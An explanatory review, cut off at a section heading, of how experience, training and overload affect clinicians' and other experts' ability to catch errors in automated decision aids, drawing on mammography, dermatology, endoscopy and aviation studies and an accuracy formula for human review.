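# Expert judgment under automated decision support: the effects of experience, training, overload and poor sleep

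## What reviewers of automated advice do, and how their judgment is measured

Automated decision support is software that gives a person a diagnosis, score, warning or recommendation to act on. Hospitals use it to warn of infections and to mark suspicious areas on scans, and pilots, control-room operators and programmers use other forms of it. In most of these settings a person still makes the final decision, but now checks an answer instead of producing one. Psychologists and human factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) have asked for decades how well people do this checking, and whether long experience improves it.

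Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute over an automated alert in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse, was listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Protocol required giving her intravenous fluids quickly. Hart examined her, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, and warned that her failing kidneys could not cope with the volume and that the fluid might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse still insisted on the fluids because of the alert, and Hart refused to give them. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

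The Nevadan's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) reports the same instruction from the supervising nurse and the same intervention by a physician. Both accounts seem to rest on Hart's own telling, and the hospital would not comment, so the case illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis, so the flag may have been right and the standard treatment still wrong for her. Hart used a fact from the bedside to recognise that the recommendation did not fit the patient. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told the magazine that such models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out much of what clinicians see, such as how a patient walks or answers questions.

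### Automation bias, complacency and two kinds of error

A decision aid is any automated system of this kind, and the reviewer is the person who can accept, change or reject what it proposes. Hart was formally the reviewer, but the charge nurse's order shows how limited the power to reject can be. In a thesis on prescribing software, Goddard sorts clinical aids partly by what triggers them. Some wait for the clinician to ask a question, while "watchdog" systems, such as a sepsis alert, run unprompted. The reviewer of a watchdog system must judge the alarms that sound and also notice the patients for whom no alarm sounded.

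Automation bias is the tendency to follow a decision aid instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, still uses the formal definition, which describes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. In an early experiment that Goddard recounts, Skitka and colleagues had students do a simulated flight task with an aid that was sometimes wrong. Those students made more errors than students who had no aid, and people often took the bad advice even after the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible.

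The errors come in two forms. A commission error is following a recommendation that is wrong: had Hart run the fluids, he would have made one. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A wearable monitor that UC Davis Health tried out on a cancer ward shows how that could happen. Managers told nurses that it could help detect haemorrhagic strokes early. But it tracked vital signs such as heart rate, temperature and breathing, and Melissa Beebe, a nurse there for 17 years, objected that these change late in a stroke, well after slurred speech or difficulty in waking the patient. A nurse who took the monitor's silence as reassurance would have missed the early signs. (The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.)

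Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. The error rate matters because someone who seldom checks a system that seldom fails may be using their attention sensibly. Researchers disagree about how far complacency differs from automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, 2010) treats them as overlapping effects, with attention central to both. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the terms interchangeably for simplicity. The distinction is useful in practice because a complacent nurse never looks for the catheter, while automation bias can also affect a nurse who has seen it but gives the alert more weight. Telling the second nurse to look harder will not help much.

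Reviewers also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting advice because it comes from a machine, even when the advice is right. Any measure of a reviewer's judgment has to count both errors, or reviewers could score well by rejecting all advice.

### Two kinds of experience

Hart had been a nurse at the hospital for 14 years when Scientific American reported his story. Those years gave him domain experience, which is time and practice in the subject itself, such as nursing, reading mammograms or flying. System experience is time spent working with a particular decision aid, including whether the person has seen it fail. Neither news account states how long Hart had worked with the sepsis alert or how often he had known it to misfire.

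PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a guide for hospital safety staff, calls the evidence on experience conflicting. Reliance on technology falls as people gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but growing familiarity with the technology can make clinicians less alert, until they doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information. Most of the conflict disappears when we distinguish knowledge of the subject from familiarity with the system. Reviewers who know the subject have independent grounds for disagreeing with the system, whereas familiarity with the system lets them judge it by its track record. A long run of correct outputs then gives them a reason, sometimes a bad one, to stop checking.

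Experience in a field is different from experience with an automated aid. A radiologist with twenty years of practice may have had a detection program for only a week, while a trainee may never have read a scan without one. A badly designed study could count either as the "experienced" user. In most workplaces the two kinds of experience also grow together, so a survey that records only years on the job cannot separate the two. Experiments can do this better by giving everyone an unfamiliar aid. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study of this kind, in which very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better than novices but still followed many of them. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that both effects occur in "naive and expert participants" is therefore compatible with domain experience helping, and rules out only the stronger claim that expertise makes people immune.

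### When practice produces sound intuition

Hart based his objection on a visible catheter and a physiological fact he could explain. Experts' reasons for disagreeing are often harder to defend. Beebe told Scientific American that she often has a feeling that something is wrong with a patient, perhaps because of how the skin looks or feels. Whether a reviewer should trust such a feeling over a high-confidence automated recommendation depends on what produced the feeling.

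The standard account of intuitive expertise is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments that exposed flawed intuitions, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose quick judgments were often impressively good. They adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. Skilled recognition therefore requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and a chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

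One of their favourable cases is neonatal intensive care, where researchers found nurses who could detect infants developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but detailed interviews about particular incidents brought out the cues. Some of these were absent from the medical literature, and a few were the reverse of the signs of infection in adults. Stock-picking is the unfavourable case because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. A trader therefore has little to learn, even over a long career.

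In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them with the disease he had predicted. Experience of reviewing a decision aid can mislead in a somewhat similar way. If a nurse treats every patient the software flags and most of them recover, the record looks the same whether the flags were right or the patients were never ill. If the nurse overrides a flag, the outcome seldom shows what the recommended treatment would have done, so even a nurse who gets excellent feedback on other parts of the job can get almost none on decisions to override.

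That gap matters because expertise is patchy. Kahneman and Klein call it "fractionated" and think this is normal. An auditor, for example, may be skilled with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, skill at reading scans may not carry over to judging when a program has misread one. Reviewers can't tell by introspection whether it has, because a baseless intuition feels much like a sound one and confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Klein stresses the ability to notice that a case fits no familiar pattern, which reviewers badly need. Kahneman and Klein both accept that experts can detect such anomalies more reliably than errors in their own thinking.

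Kahneman and Klein also give a reason for caution about overriding automated advice. They cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgment with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and human judgment did better in 8. Kahneman and Klein attribute the mechanical advantage to noisy, hard-to-predict tasks, in which a formula does better by applying weak cues consistently. In such tasks, a reviewer who overrides the formula on a hunch will often be wrong. They still want people to supervise algorithms, partly because conditions change, but they note that people grow passive when an algorithm is in charge.

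### Years in practice

By this account, years of experience improve judgment only to the extent that they allow people to learn. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that decision expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions. The best-known test comes from medicine. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, gathered 62 evaluations that related physicians' knowledge or quality of care to their age or years in practice. In 32 of them (52%), performance fell with experience on every outcome measured. Another 13 found a decline on some outcomes and no association on the rest, and 13 found no association on any outcome. In two, performance rose with experience and then fell. Only two found an overall improvement with experience, one of them on every outcome.

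These figures do not show that judgment decays. All twelve studies of knowledge found that it declined with age or years in practice, but they largely tested current knowledge, such as newer heart-attack treatments, HIV and the indications for transfusion. Many of the other evaluations measured adherence to guidelines. A physician who trained before a guideline existed can score badly on it and still be very good at recognising a sick patient. Choudhry and colleagues treated age and years in practice as interchangeable, so their review cannot separate ageing from out-of-date training. They also counted results without pooling effect sizes. American Medical News (2005) reported that they acknowledged that judgment, which is hard to measure, might improve with age. The strongest study of patient outcomes, which covered 39,007 people with heart attacks, estimated that mortality rose by 0.5%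 for each year since the doctor's graduation, with a standard error of 0.27%, so the estimate is slightly less than two standard errors from zero.

Later reviews are more favorable to experience. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* found no clear link between experience and overall quality, but found that more experienced physicians gave safer care, particularly in surgery. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 17 observational studies covering about 7.3 million patients. Older surgeons generally had lower patient mortality, though the differences in operative mortality were inconsistent and often insignificant. In the three studies of non-surgical care, some evidence favored younger physicians. This split would fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since a surgeon often learns within hours or days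 that something has gone wrong. But it is a weak test of those conditions, because Heybati and colleagues rated all 17 studies as having at least a moderate risk of bias, and older and younger doctors may treat different kinds of patients.

These reviews rule out using a doctor's years in practice as a proxy for the ability to catch errors in a machine's advice, although none of them was designed to measure how doctors handle such advice.

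### The accuracy rule

Two numbers measure that ability directly. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes. Silence counts as an output, so a missing alert is a wrong output when the patient is ill. Perfect "appropriate reliance", Romeo and Conti's term for using the system when it is right and not when it is wrong, would mean *d* = 1 and *f* = 0.

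Suppose the system is right with probability *a*. The reviewer leaves a fraction 1 − *f* of those right outputs alone, and rescues a fraction *d* of the wrong ones, so that

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*.

The system alone would score *a*. Review therefore improves accuracy only when the errors it removes outnumber the errors it adds:

(1 − *a*)*d* > *af*.

The figures below show the results per 1,000 cases for a reviewer who catches 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly changes 2% of right ones (*d* = 0.6, *f* = 0.02).

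| System accuracy (*a*) | Wrong outputs put right | Right outputs spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 120 | 16 | 0.904 |
| 0.90 | 60 | 18 | 0.942 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 19 | 0.961 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 19.8 | 0.976 |

The same reviewer, with the same *d* and *f*, raises accuracy with the 95% system and lowers it with the 99% one. The crossover is at *a* = *d*/(*d* + *f*), here about 0.968. Above it, catching more errors may not be enough. At *a* = 0.99, a reviewer who caught every error but still spoiled 2% of right outputs would finish at 0.980, below the system alone. To break even at the original *d*, the reviewer would have to bring *f* down to about 0.6%.

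This rule compares the aid alone with the aid plus a reviewer. Many experiments instead measure how the aid changes the reviewer's performance. Goddard cites a study by Friedman and colleagues of two diagnostic programs, in which the advice led doctors to add the correct diagnosis to their list in 12% of cases and to drop their own correct diagnosis in 6%. On balance, the programs helped the doctors, but these percentages don't measure whether the doctors improved on the programs.

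How often people agree with the system is an even worse measure, though Goddard lists it among the usual ones. With a 95% accurate system, the reviewer in the example agrees about 95.1% of the time. Someone who overrides 4.9% of outputs at random agrees just as often, but their final accuracy is at best about 0.906. To tell the two apart, experimenters need to know which outputs were wrong and have enough wrong outputs for a reliable comparison. A 99% accurate system makes only ten errors per 1,000 cases, so experimenters usually plant errors at a much higher rate than a working system would produce.

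Workload, lost sleep, training, workplace rules and deskilling (the loss of unaided ability after a system has taken over part of a task) all matter because they change *d* and *f*. Many influences will change both at once. For example, a warning that makes reviewers more suspicious of everything should raise both the catch rate, *d*, and the false override rate, *f*. At *a* = 0.95, one extra percentage point of *f* cancels the gain from 19 extra points of *d*. At *a* = 0.99, it cancels the gain from 99.

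Errors often differ in how much harm they do, which the calculations above ignore. If letting a wrong output stand does harm *L*, and spoiling a right one does harm *S*, review reduces total harm when (1 − *a*)*dL* > *afS*. For the example reviewer and the 99% system, that happens once *L* is more than 3.3 times *S*. A hospital could therefore reasonably keep a reviewer who lowers the percentage of correct decisions, provided the errors that person catches are the deadly ones. Review also takes time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. Staff must evaluate each one at the bedside, and Mitchell complains that this pulls nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

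## Whether experts resist wrong advice better than novices

Experienced reviewers should catch more wrong advice if their experience gives them independent grounds for disagreeing with it. The best-known test of this is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they were told was an AI system. The researchers had in fact chosen its suggestions beforehand. For each image, the system suggested a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for breast images, which helps determine the patient's next step in care. All ten suggestions in the practice cases were correct. In the 40 test cases that followed, 28 were correct and 12 were wrong.

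| Readers | Right when the aid was right | Right when the aid was wrong | Accuracy over the 40 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |
| Aid alone | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Wrong advice made every group less accurate, but the very experienced radiologists were still right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the advice was wrong. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a report by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Dratsch told RSNA that the team had expected wrong advice to sway the less experienced radiologists and was surprised that it harmed the very experienced ones too.

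When the aid was right, the three groups scored within three percentage points of one another, so a department head who looked only at those results could not tell which readers would cope when it failed. The inexperienced readers were also more easily swayed when the aid proposed too high a category. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias towards its suggestion, against 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

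The last column of the table applies the accuracy rule with *a* = 0.7. The very experienced readers get about half a case in 40 more right than the aid alone, and the other two groups get fewer right than the aid. Even that small lead depends on the aid being poor. The very experienced readers had a catch rate of 45.5% and changed 17.7% of right suggestions, and a reviewer with those rates stops adding accuracy once the aid is right more than 72% of the time. Some of that 17.7% probably reflects radiologists' ordinary disagreement over neighbouring BI-RADS categories, which also occurs without an aid.

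These totals are approximate. If the percentages for right advice include the ten practice cases, and readers got all ten right, the very experienced group's total drops to about 67% and the inexperienced group's to about 57%. The published means also do not fit a complete set of ratings. The five members of the very experienced group would have made 60 ratings of the 12 wrongly advised cases, but 45.5% of 60 is 27.3, which is not a whole number. At least one case or a few ratings must be missing. A lead of one percentage point over the aid is therefore too small to interpret. The gap between 45.5% and 19.8% is more reliable because it is large compared with the spread within each group (standard deviations of 9 and 14 points).

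A bigger limitation is that the radiologists never read the same mammograms without advice. The very experienced readers may have done better partly because they knew the right category more often and partly because they were more willing to contradict the aid, but the experiment cannot separate the two. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats simulated reading experiments like this one as sources of hypotheses, and concludes that they do not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

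### Knowing the answer and holding on to it

Studies that record a first answer before showing the advice can separate knowledge from firmness. Take the cases on which the aid is wrong, and suppose that the reviewer would get a share *s* of them right alone. When the aid disagrees, the reviewer keeps a share *k* of those right answers. In the other cases the reviewer starts out wrong as well, but a small share *r* comes right anyway, perhaps on a second look. The catch rate is then

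*d* = *sk* + (1 − *s*)*r*.

Experience could raise *s* (knowledge of the subject) or *k* (firmness under disagreement). Firmness alone causes errors, because someone who sticks to every answer will also stick to the wrong ones when the aid is right.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 primary care physicians and medical students in Sweden looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums for 30 seconds each. For each photograph, they chose between a normal eardrum, an acute infection, and fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with invented probability scores that favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three. The first two columns of figures below cover only those three images.

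| Clinical experience | Right without advice | Right after wrong advice | Automation bias index | Harmful aversion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 0.9 | 0.68 |

The automation bias index measures how often people who were right at first abandoned their answer after seeing wrong advice. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an odds ratio, but with samples of this size it is very close to the number of right answers abandoned divided by the number kept. Students had an index of 1.4, which means they abandoned about 58% of their right answers. The most experienced physicians had an index of 0.9, which means they abandoned about 47%. Resistance to wrong advice therefore increased with experience,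 but only modestly.

Hedman and colleagues conclude from the index of 0.9 that incorrect suggestions did not mislead the most experienced group. Their accuracy figures contradict this. After wrong advice, that group's accuracy fell by 20 points, slightly more than the students' 18. An index below 1 means only that these physicians kept a right answer somewhat more often than they gave it up. The experienced group still finished far ahead of the students because it was far more accurate to begin with. By a rough calculation, if students had the experienced group's knowledge but still gave way as readily as students do, the share of wrongly advised images on which they kept a right answer would rise from about 15% to 23%. If they had only their own knowledge but gave way no more readily than the experienced group, it would rise to only 18%.

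The second index covers people who answered wrongly at first and then saw correct advice. It is roughly the number of wrong answers they kept divided by the number they corrected, and it also fell with experience. Students kept slightly more than half of their wrong answers, while the most experienced physicians kept about 40%. In this study, then, more experienced people were better at both rejecting wrong advice and accepting correct advice. General suspicion of the aid would have lowered the first index but raised the second.

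The results rest on three images, which all groups found harder than the other 18 even without advice. Participants also sometimes changed their diagnosis on second viewing for reasons unrelated to the aid. When their first answer and the aid's advice were both right, they still got the image wrong the second time in 9% of decisions (284 of 3,132), compared with the 54% who abandoned right answers after wrong advice.

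Dermatologists in a German study held to their own answers much more firmly. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15.5 years in the field, to rate 24 skin lesions on a sliding scale from benign to malignant. They then saw a rating from an aid they knew to be about 80% accurate, and could move the slider. The aid was wrong on five lesions. Dermatologists who had been right kept their answer against wrong advice in 86% of cases (487 of 569). Those who had been wrong accepted correct advice in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384).

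Despite their high firmness, the dermatologists had a catch rate of only 44%, because they were right without help on just 51% of the wrongly advised lesions and kept 86% of those correct answers. Their firmness also limited how much they gained from the aid. Their accuracy over all 24 lesions rose from 63% to 65%, while copying the aid every time would have given 79%.

Much of the contrast with the ear study may come from the layout of the task. In the skin study, the first answer stayed on the screen and stood unless the dermatologist changed it. In the ear study, participants had to diagnose the pictures again in a new order. When the aid confirmed a correct answer, the dermatologists changed to a wrong one in only 6 of 2,853 cases, about 0.2%, compared with 9% in the ear study. Küper and colleagues also scored any final rating between 41 and 60 as incorrect, so a dermatologist who had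 wrongly chosen "probably benign" and moved to the middle of the scale after good advice was still scored as incorrect.

Dermatologists gave way to wrong advice more often in an earlier experiment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy in Dermoscopic Melanoma Image Classification* (2020), 12 board-certified dermatologists worked with a real neural network on 100 images each. When they had been right and the network was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in 39% of cases (confidence interval 23% to 56%), compared with 14% in the German study. One possible reason is that Küper and colleagues chose the aid's errors at random, regardless of difficulty. A real network may tend to fail on lesions that look like something else, where dermatologists also have least reason to feel sure. If so, experiments with randomly planted errors make experts look better at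 catching mistakes than they would be in a clinic. Taking the network's advice still helped overall in the earlier study, raising average accuracy from 65.0% to 73.6%.

### Smaller experiments

Two small studies found a larger advantage for experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers examine 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI aid and once without. In some scans, the aid marked a harmless vessel as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the aid, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The study includes the unaided comparison that the Cologne experiment lacks. But with nine readers split into three levels of experience, one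 unusually stubborn or suggestible person could shape a whole group's result.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that underlines passages in a child's medical notes that match the diagnostic criteria for autism and then suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real cases, two of them with the software. When the software's suggestion was wrong, those who had finished medical training were right 67% of the time and trainees were never right. When it was correct, trainees were right 69% of the time and the trained clinicians 56%. Leroy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that expertise protects against bad advice but also makes people neglect good advice.

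The percentages look dramatic because the counts are small. Participants made ten decisions after wrong advice, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians, and the clinicians got four of their six right. The reversal under right advice is a difference of two decisions, 11 out of 16 against 9 out of 16. One of the two cases with wrong advice was also flawed, because its notes still included, by mistake, a sentence stating that the child had autism. Participants were deciding whether to refer the child for evaluation, and a cautious clinician may reasonably refer a child who turns out not to be autistic. The interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the study is too small to show how large either effect is.

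*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), another mammography experiment, found that average error did not differ significantly with experience of reading mammograms, or with experience of AI and older computer-aided detection. Readers with little experience of such aids had a mean error of 0.05 and those with much experience 0.06, with standard deviations above 0.8. Means so close to zero with so wide a spread imply that over-diagnoses and under-diagnoses cancelled out. The average could stay the same even if experienced readers made far fewer mistakes, so this result is weak evidence that experience gives no advantage.

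### Experts who reject right advice

Experts can also go wrong by discounting good advice from an algorithm, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes research in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes then discounted its advice, even when it demonstrably outperformed human judgment. Leroy and colleagues describe studies from several fields in which non-experts preferred algorithmic decisions and experts did not. The experts' preference is understandable, because their own judgment has served them well for years. Whether it does harm depends on how their accuracy compares with the algorithm's.

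*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest-sounding claim of harm. In the study, 22 endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, with and without an AI aid. The paper reports that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one when the aid was right (p = 0.042), and suggests that algorithm aversion explains this.

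That result is based on only eleven decisions. When the aid was right, 5 of the experts' 21 changes of mind went from right to wrong, compared with 6 of the non-experts' 76. Non-experts made many more changes for the better, which lowers the share of their changes that were harmful. Out of all the cases in which the endoscopist and the aid were both right at first, experts abandoned the right answer in 5 of 183 (2.7%) and non-experts in 6 of 457 (1.3%). "Aversion" is also an odd name for these cases, since the aid agreed with the endoscopist's first answer. Ordinary inconsistency between two viewings, as seen in the ear study, could explain several of them.

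Keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice is a better sign of aversion. When endoscopists had been wrong and the aid was right, experts kept their answer in 41 of 57 cases (72%) and non-experts in 113 of 183 (62%). The difference is in the direction that Roser and colleagues propose, but chance could easily produce it in samples of this size. Experts had no advantage in resisting wrong advice. They abandoned 5 of 18 right answers (28%), and non-experts abandoned 15 of 52 (29%).

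The comparison was unlikely to find a large effect of experience because the two groups were similarly experienced. The four experts averaged 15 years of practice and about 71 Barrett's cases a year, and the 18 non-experts averaged 10 years and about 60 cases. On the decisions compared, the experts were right 71% of the time without the aid and the non-experts 68%, while the aid was right about 85% of the time. With the aid, the experts were right 74% of the time and the non-experts 75%, and both groups would have done better by deferring to it more. When asked afterwards why they had ignored the aid, endoscopists often could not give a specific reason and said that it "did not feel right". Kahneman and Klein argue that such a feeling deserves weight only when it comes from prolonged practice with good feedback.

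Radiologists reading knee scans showed the same reluctance more strongly. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 12 certified radiologists judged 120 MRI scans, first alone and then with a simulated aid that was right 80% of the time. Their index of self-anchoring compares how often readers kept a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they accepted the advice. With plain advice, the index was 3.5 for specialists and 6.4 for sub-specialists, who had narrower expertise. When the aid also showed a map of the image regions behind its diagnosis, the values were 4.2 and 8.7. The confidence intervals for the two groups overlap, so the evidence that sub-specialists were more reluctant is only suggestive. Both groups clearly rejected right advice much more often than they accepted it, and neither was prone to follow wrong advice.

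The radiologists' reluctance did less harm than it might seem, because they were right 79% of the time alone, almost exactly as often as the aid. On average they had no reason to prefer its answer to their own, though they could still have gained by noticing which was right in a given case. In a heart-tracing experiment in the same paper, participants were right 56% of the time and the aid 70%. Novices who received plain advice changed about a quarter of their answers, always towards the aid, and became much more accurate. Experts changed fewer than one in ten. Novices act sensibly when they defer to a more accurate aid, even though they will then adopt some of its errors.

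This helps explain the fall in harmful aversion among the Swedish physicians. To correct a wrong answer after seeing the right advice, a reviewer must recognise that the advice is right. That is easier than reaching the diagnosis unprompted, but it still takes knowledge, and the most experienced physicians knew noticeably more about eardrums than the students did. The Barrett's experts were only slightly more skilled than their colleagues, so they were little better at telling when the aid had detected something they had missed.

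Among the German dermatologists, experience seems to have changed willingness to accept advice more than the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Küper and colleagues estimate that each further year in dermatology, by lowering trust in the aid, reduced acceptance of right advice by about 0.1 percentage points and increased the share of their own right answers that dermatologists kept by about the same amount. Twenty years would change each by only about two points. The first effect lowers accuracy and the second raises it, which may explain why established dermatologists gained about as much from the aid as those with five years or fewer. Accuracy rose from 64.1% to 65.2% among established dermatologists and from 63.5% to 64.3% among the less experienced.

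### Why the results differ

Years in practice are a rough measure of skill, which alone would blur the findings. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who gained from the aid, and weaker readers did not consistently gain more. The study is far larger than any of the mammography or endoscopy experiments, and it is strong evidence against assigning aids, or the duty of checking them, by seniority. It does not refute the Cologne result, because a reader's overall gain combines the response to right advice with the response to wrong advice. A veteran who catches more errors but ignores more good suggestions can show the same net gain as a novice who does neither. The study did find that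 inaccurate predictions from the aid worsened the radiologists' performance.

Confidence partly explains who gives way to an aid. *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the inexperienced readers in Cologne were less confident in their own ratings than the other two groups. In the knee study, Campagner and colleagues found that only the less confident radiologists did not clearly favour their own wrong answers over right advice from the aid without explanations, and every change they made with it was an improvement. When explanations were added, their changes did more harm than good. Confidence makes readers keep wrong answers as much as right ones, so it helps only to the extent that it tracks accuracy. Among the Barrett's endoscopists, experts were more confident than non-experts whether or not the aid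 was right, but barely more accurate.

People do not always reject advice they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, a series of invented patients with recommendations that were wrong slightly more than half the time. The clinicians reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 50% of them. They rejected 16% of the right ones. The researchers did not ask for a diagnosis before showing the advice, so some clinicians may have had a vague doubt but no alternative answer. Experts may have an advantage partly because they can say what the right answer is as well as notice that something looks wrong.

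These experiments all show people the evidence and ask for a judgment, whereas pilots and control-room operators often have to decide for themselves when to look. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Kathleen Mosier and others in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones, the reverse of the pattern in Cologne. An omission error in a cockpit might be failing to correct a drift in altitude because no alert has sounded, even though the altimeter reading differs from the flight plan. Knowing how to interpret an altimeter doesn't prevent this error if the pilot hasn't checked it.

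Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when people never consult the contrary evidence, like the nurse who does not look for the catheter, and strong when they know of it and follow the system anyway. Domain experience should help most against the strong form, because it helps people give the contrary evidence its proper weight, and less against the weak form. The experienced pilots may have been more prone to the weak form, because their hours flying automated aircraft were also hours of watching the automation work. The radiologists in Cologne were all using their aid for the first time, so their domain experience was not mixed with experience of the system. The finding about pilots is therefore a poor guide to the effect of flying knowledge alone, but it may be a good guide to experienced staff who have worked with the same system for years.

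Pilots also make commission errors, and the form of the advice matters greatly. In an earlier simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist wrongly instructed pilots with an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. All were trained pilots, and their instruments contradicted the advice.

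The remaining difference is the information the reviewer has and the aid lacks. Most reading experiments give the person and the aid the same picture, which removes much of the information an expert would use at work. The Swedish physicians judged still photographs of eardrums. In a clinic they could also have tested whether the eardrum moved, which Hedman and colleagues call essential for detecting fluid behind it. The panel that set the correct answers had pressure measurements and clinical data from the real children. Participants were given the same two short sentences with every image, describing an invented boy with earache and a cold.

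Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who had their own sources of information as well as a computer-generated risk score, were less likely to go along with the score when it was wrong. The screeners take telephone reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. A technical fault had caused the system to display wrong scores for some of the reports. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared how screeners had responded to accurate and erroneous ones. Screeners often overrode the erroneous scores, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

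Nobody had planted these errors or told the screeners to look for them, so the evidence is more realistic than an experiment with a sham aid. The screeners also had the caller's account and the county's records to compare with the score, much as Hart had the catheter below his patient's collarbone. A score distorted by faulty input data can conflict with those records when an error by a working model may not, so the faults in Allegheny County may have been easier than most to catch. The study compared right scores with wrong ones but did not compare veteran screeners with new recruits. It therefore supports giving reviewers independent information whatever their seniority, but does not show how much better a veteran would use it.

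## What people learn from working with a system that is usually right

Independent information helps only reviewers who keep consulting it. Human factors researchers use a feedback loop to explain why people stop. Each correct recommendation slightly raises the reviewer's trust in the aid, so the reviewer puts less effort into checking the next one. That one is usually correct too, so the lighter check saves time and does no harm, which encourages the reviewer to check even less. The more reliable the aid, the longer this loop can run before anything interrupts it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, compare the loop to "learned carelessness".

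When reviewers notice that an aid has failed, they trust it less and start checking its output again. Reichenbach and colleagues expected one failure to outweigh many successes, because earlier research had found that a single failure could sharply reduce operators' trust in a system. If they were right, reviewers' checking habits should depend more on whether they have caught the aid making a mistake than on how long they have used it.

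### The life-support experiments

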